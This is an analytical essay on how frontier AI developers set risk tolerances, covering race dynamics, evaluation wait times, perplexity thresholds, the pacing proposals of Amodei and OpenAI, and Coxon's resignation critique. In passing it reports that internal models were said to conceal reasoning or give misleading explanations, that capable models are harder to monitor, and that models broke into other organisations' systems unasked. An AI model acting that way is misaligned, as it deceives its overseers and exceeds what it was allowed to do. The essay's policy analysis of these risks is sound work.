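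Business Standard, relaying a report by Axios, describes a concern that faster AI development will leave researchers less time to evaluate each successor model and build safeguards. Axios' sources also claimed that some advanced internal models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning or giving misleading explanations. If that is true, researchers may have less time to interpret evidence that is becoming harder to interpret.

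METR's review of one section of Anthropic's August Risk Report took about 11 weeks. Under Anthropic's 14-day wait, a new model could spend about nine weeks helping to build its successor before a review of that length ended. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. A 60-day wait would be too short for such a review, and a 90-day wait would leave about two weeks to decide how to respond to the findings.

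OpenAI has proposed a measure that developers could use earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. At a perplexity of 10, the model is as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own progress despite the commercial sensitivity. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other tests to set thresholds for the whole industry.

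Unlike a test of 40 hacking problems, which a model can complete, perplexity has no obvious point at which models get a perfect score. But companies would have to use the same text and scoring method to compare their results. Perplexity also measures ability rather than harm, and further training might make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Perplexity could help a regulator decide which models need a careful risk estimate, but someone would still have to produce the estimate.

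A conduct rule can cover some of this gap. The developer could require someone outside the research team to sign a risk estimate, including a margin for error, before any large training run starts. The rule can't make the estimate accurate, but it stops the developer from treating a missing estimate as permission to proceed.

### The argument from competition

A company that stays within its tolerance may lose customers and researchers to a company that doesn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. The table below gives invented profits for a developer with one rival. Each company adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe if it stays within its tolerance, and 10 in 10,000 if it doesn't.

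| | Rival keeps to its tolerance | Rival exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps to its tolerance | Profit 50, total risk 2 in 10,000 | Profit 20, total risk 11 in 10,000 |
| Developer exceeds it | Profit 80, total risk 11 in 10,000 | Profit 45, total risk 20 in 10,000 |

The developer earns more by exceeding its tolerance, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both exceed their tolerances. Each then earns 45 instead of 50, and total risk is ten times higher than it needed to be.

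The trap depends on companies leaving most of the harm from a catastrophe out of their accounts. A developer that exceeds its tolerance gains 25 or 30 units and adds 9 in 10,000 to the risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe does 100,000 units of harm, that adds 90 units of expected harm. A developer that counted all of it would stay within its tolerance even if its rival didn't.

A company that cares about the public may still have a reason to exceed its tolerance. Suppose a careful developer can stay in business only by doing so, which would add 2 in 10,000 to the chance of a catastrophe, while a careless rival adds 6 in 10,000. If the careful developer stops, its customers and researchers move to the rival, nobody is left to demonstrate safer methods, and the rival's risk rises to 9 in 10,000. Stopping would therefore raise the total risk from 8 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000.

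Anthropic's strategy rests on a similar argument, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". As one example, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies soon become more interested in the practice. He believes that by operating this way, Anthropic can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company.

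The result reverses if the careful developer's presence makes its rival hurry. If the careful developer adds a risk of 2 in 10,000, and its rival adds 6 in 10,000 with a competitor and 5 in 10,000 without one, the total is 8 in 10,000 if the careful developer continues and 5 in 10,000 if it stops. Continuing is better only if stopping would raise the rival's risk by more than 2 in 10,000. Amodei gives examples of companies copying good practices, but doesn't estimate how much stopping would raise a rival's risk. He accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

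He also accepts, in a footnote, that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. This weakens the case for exceeding a tolerance, since a developer could stay within it, fall to second place and still set an example. Mowshowitz makes the same point in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and adds that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices.

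The most damaging objection is that every developer can think of itself as the careful one. If five companies each exceed their tolerance to stop the other four from taking the lead, the tolerances no longer limit any of them. The argument could be sound for whichever company really is the safest, but each company judges that for itself and would benefit from concluding that it is.

Amodei also rejects a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives his estimate that American laboratories are sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A lead of that size leaves room for some caution. If American developers had a nine-month lead and progressed at four-fifths of their Chinese rivals' pace, the lead would last 45 months, provided the rivals neither sped up nor copied their work. Competition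 with China is a reason to limit how long American companies go slowly, but it doesn't rule out slowing down, which Amodei agrees they should do.

### When a limit depends on rivals

Anthropic replaced its pledge to stop with promises to delay, which depend on what its competitors do. In a hypothetical industry, five developers all have policies of this kind. Each starts by tolerating a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year but may match the risk of its most careless competitor. If one developer raises its risk to 1 in 1,000 and the other four follow, the industry's total risk rises from 5 in 10,000 to 5 in 1,000, even though four of the five companies have kept to their written policies.

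Limits can drift upwards even if nobody is reckless, because developers can't see inside one another's laboratories. OpenAI complained in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. If every developer overestimates its rivals' risk by 20% and raises its own limit to match, the limit grows by 20% each round and is more than ten times higher after 13 rounds.

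A developer can safely let its limit depend on what rivals do if their actions can only make it stricter. For example, it could keep a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 on catastrophic risk whatever happens, and promise to lower it to 1 in 100,000 if its three largest rivals did the same. Its rivals would then have a reason to agree, and no company could use another's recklessness as an excuse.

The companies would need a way to check on one another. Amodei's September essay proposed embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with the same kind of access as employees. It compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to accept them without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI followed, which is some evidence for the Race to the Top. Mowshowitz welcomes both commitments but finds that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly to protect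 trade secrets. Amodei also warned that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

Both companies made some sacrifices on their own that autumn. OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, from November to January. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic will wait longer if its safety and security work isn't ready. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to that work and is moving more than 100 others.

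These are real sacrifices, but they are weak evidence that a tolerance would bind. Neither company was responding to a published risk level, so either could have chosen a shorter delay without breaking a promise. According to Diario TI, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's delay is small compared with the race as a whole. Investors did not seem alarmed by it. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement (Parekh 2026, in *AI*), though one morning's price can have many causes. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that both companies continued to release their most advanced models after calling for a slower pace. Both said they meant to moderate their work, not stop it.

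### What Amodei and OpenAI propose

At the start of his second essay, Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and isn't fixed like the odds in a roll of dice. If he is right, developers can often make a project acceptable by making it safer, as the invented developer did with project C.

That doesn't tell a developer when a project is safe enough. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks it can be, or how he would find out that he was wrong. A promise to stop if the company changes its mind has no indicator or trigger. It also leaves the decision to people who have built their careers on the belief that AI can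 be built safely.

Amodei lists the benefits of AI among his reasons for not pausing. A developer with a fixed tolerance can use benefits to choose among projects that stay within it. If the developer also uses benefits to decide whether to stop, it is weighing them against harm, and the tolerance is no longer fixed.

His legislative proposals address all three weaknesses of the constrained choice. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and when they released it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. The wait of 60 to 90 days would slow recursive self-improvement, and regulators could stop a company from training or deploying a model that passed a capability threshold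 without matching improvements in safety.

A law of this kind would also apply to a company's domestic rivals, so holding back would put the company at much less of a disadvantage. But Amodei left the thresholds to a qualified agency and suggested no values. If the agency set them only in terms of capability, as the companies have done, the public still wouldn't know how much risk it was being asked to bear. According to Diario TI, Charlie Bullock of LawAI doubts that the essays reflect what Anthropic lobbies for, which he described as minimal oversight.

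OpenAI's statement, signed by Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, came out the same day and sets out two principles. The first is a limit on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, on the grounds that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. The limit could rise as human abilities grow and confidence in safety measures increases. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

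A developer can raise its limit on capability without raising its tolerance for risk. If better safeguards halve the danger of a given ability, the developer can build a somewhat more capable model without adding any risk. But this works only if the developer becomes more confident in its safeguards because they have improved. OpenAI doesn't say how much risk should remain after safeguards, so its confidence could also rise because a year had passed without an accident, and it would then be tolerating more risk.

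The second principle puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is right when estimates are poor. OpenAI wants the test for the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. That test is more specific than "adequate", and a company could fail it. Someone still has to judge the proof, but Diario TI observes that OpenAI relies on standards agreed between companies and gives government no specific role. In June, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Without a government or another independent judge, companies that want to pass a threshold would decide together what counts as proof.

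OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over the future. This is worded as an absolute limit, and the company said every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. But the commitment would bind OpenAI only if someone could show in advance that a particular training run would lead to loss of control.

### Coxon's criticism

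Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

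His criticism carries some weight because he had worked on training models at both companies and gave up his shares by leaving when he did. But Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to beat a competitor. He worried that competition would wear down the companies' limits as the pressure increased, because people who have to race will "cut corners" or skip steps in the oversight process.

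Small compromises could make projects seem to fit within the tolerance without anyone deciding to break a rule. Suppose the developer estimates project C's risk by multiplying four probabilities, and a tired team lowers each of them by 30%. The estimated risk falls from 2 in 10,000 to about 4.8 in 100,000. All three projects now seem to fit within the tolerance, although the developer has added no safeguards and no single error is large enough to attract attention. A written limit can't prevent this by itself. The developer also needs people who would rather lose the project than understate its risk, or assessors who don't know how their answers will affect the result.

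Coxon's description of Anthropic suggests that employees who take catastrophe very seriously may be willing to break a tolerance if they are convinced that a rival would do worse. This danger is less obvious than the risk that employees who don't take catastrophe seriously will ignore a tolerance they think is pointless. A company therefore can't protect its tolerance just by hiring people who worry about AI.

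IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes Coxon as saying that current models pose no risk of extinction, which is close to Hubinger's view. They disagree more about what to do. Hubinger thinks Anthropic is trying its best, although he admits it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Coxon thinks preventing a global race may require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He is more hopeful about American companies. Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" that might make those companies more willing to agree on a slower pace.

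### When the three attitudes are consistent

A developer can always keep to its tolerance by doing less. In the example, it can pursue projects A and B, gain 40 units of value and wait for safeguards that make C acceptable. This is still aggressive research, because the developer pursues every valuable project its limits allow.

The conflict begins when the developer also insists on keeping up with its rivals. If keeping up requires at least 80 units of value, and C has no safeguards yet, no combination of projects is both valuable enough and safe enough. The developer then has to either fall behind or abandon its tolerance. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that "being at the frontier is priority zero". A company that meant this literally would abandon its tolerance.

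The first condition for consistency is therefore that the company is willing to lose its lead. Anthropic's and OpenAI's delays suggest that both will give up some of a lead, but Anthropic's policy doesn't commit the company to stopping when a careless rival is close behind, which is when a fixed tolerance would set it back the most.

The tolerance also has to be a number that covers training and internal use as well as release, and none of the leading developers has published such a number. Someone outside the research team has to estimate the risk before each dangerous step, allow for error in the estimate, and have the power to stop the work. Parts of this exist, as OpenAI reviews models before employees may use them for practical work, and METR has examined Anthropic's evidence in detail. But METR finished its review months after the models it covered went into use, and neither OpenAI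 nor Anthropic has shown that it can estimate a risk of 1 in 10,000 to within a factor of three.

The conduct rules are the easiest of the three to combine with the others. They rule out some profitable projects, but an honest company can tell whether its staff have followed them, and a rule against starting work without an estimate directly supports the tolerance. Developers can't yet promise that their models will follow such rules, as models have broken into other organisations' systems without being asked.

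A developer could adopt a fixed tolerance now, without waiting for a law or for its rivals. It would have to choose its projects assuming that its estimates might be badly wrong. In the example, it would pursue only project A until it could measure the risk of the others more accurately or make those projects much safer.
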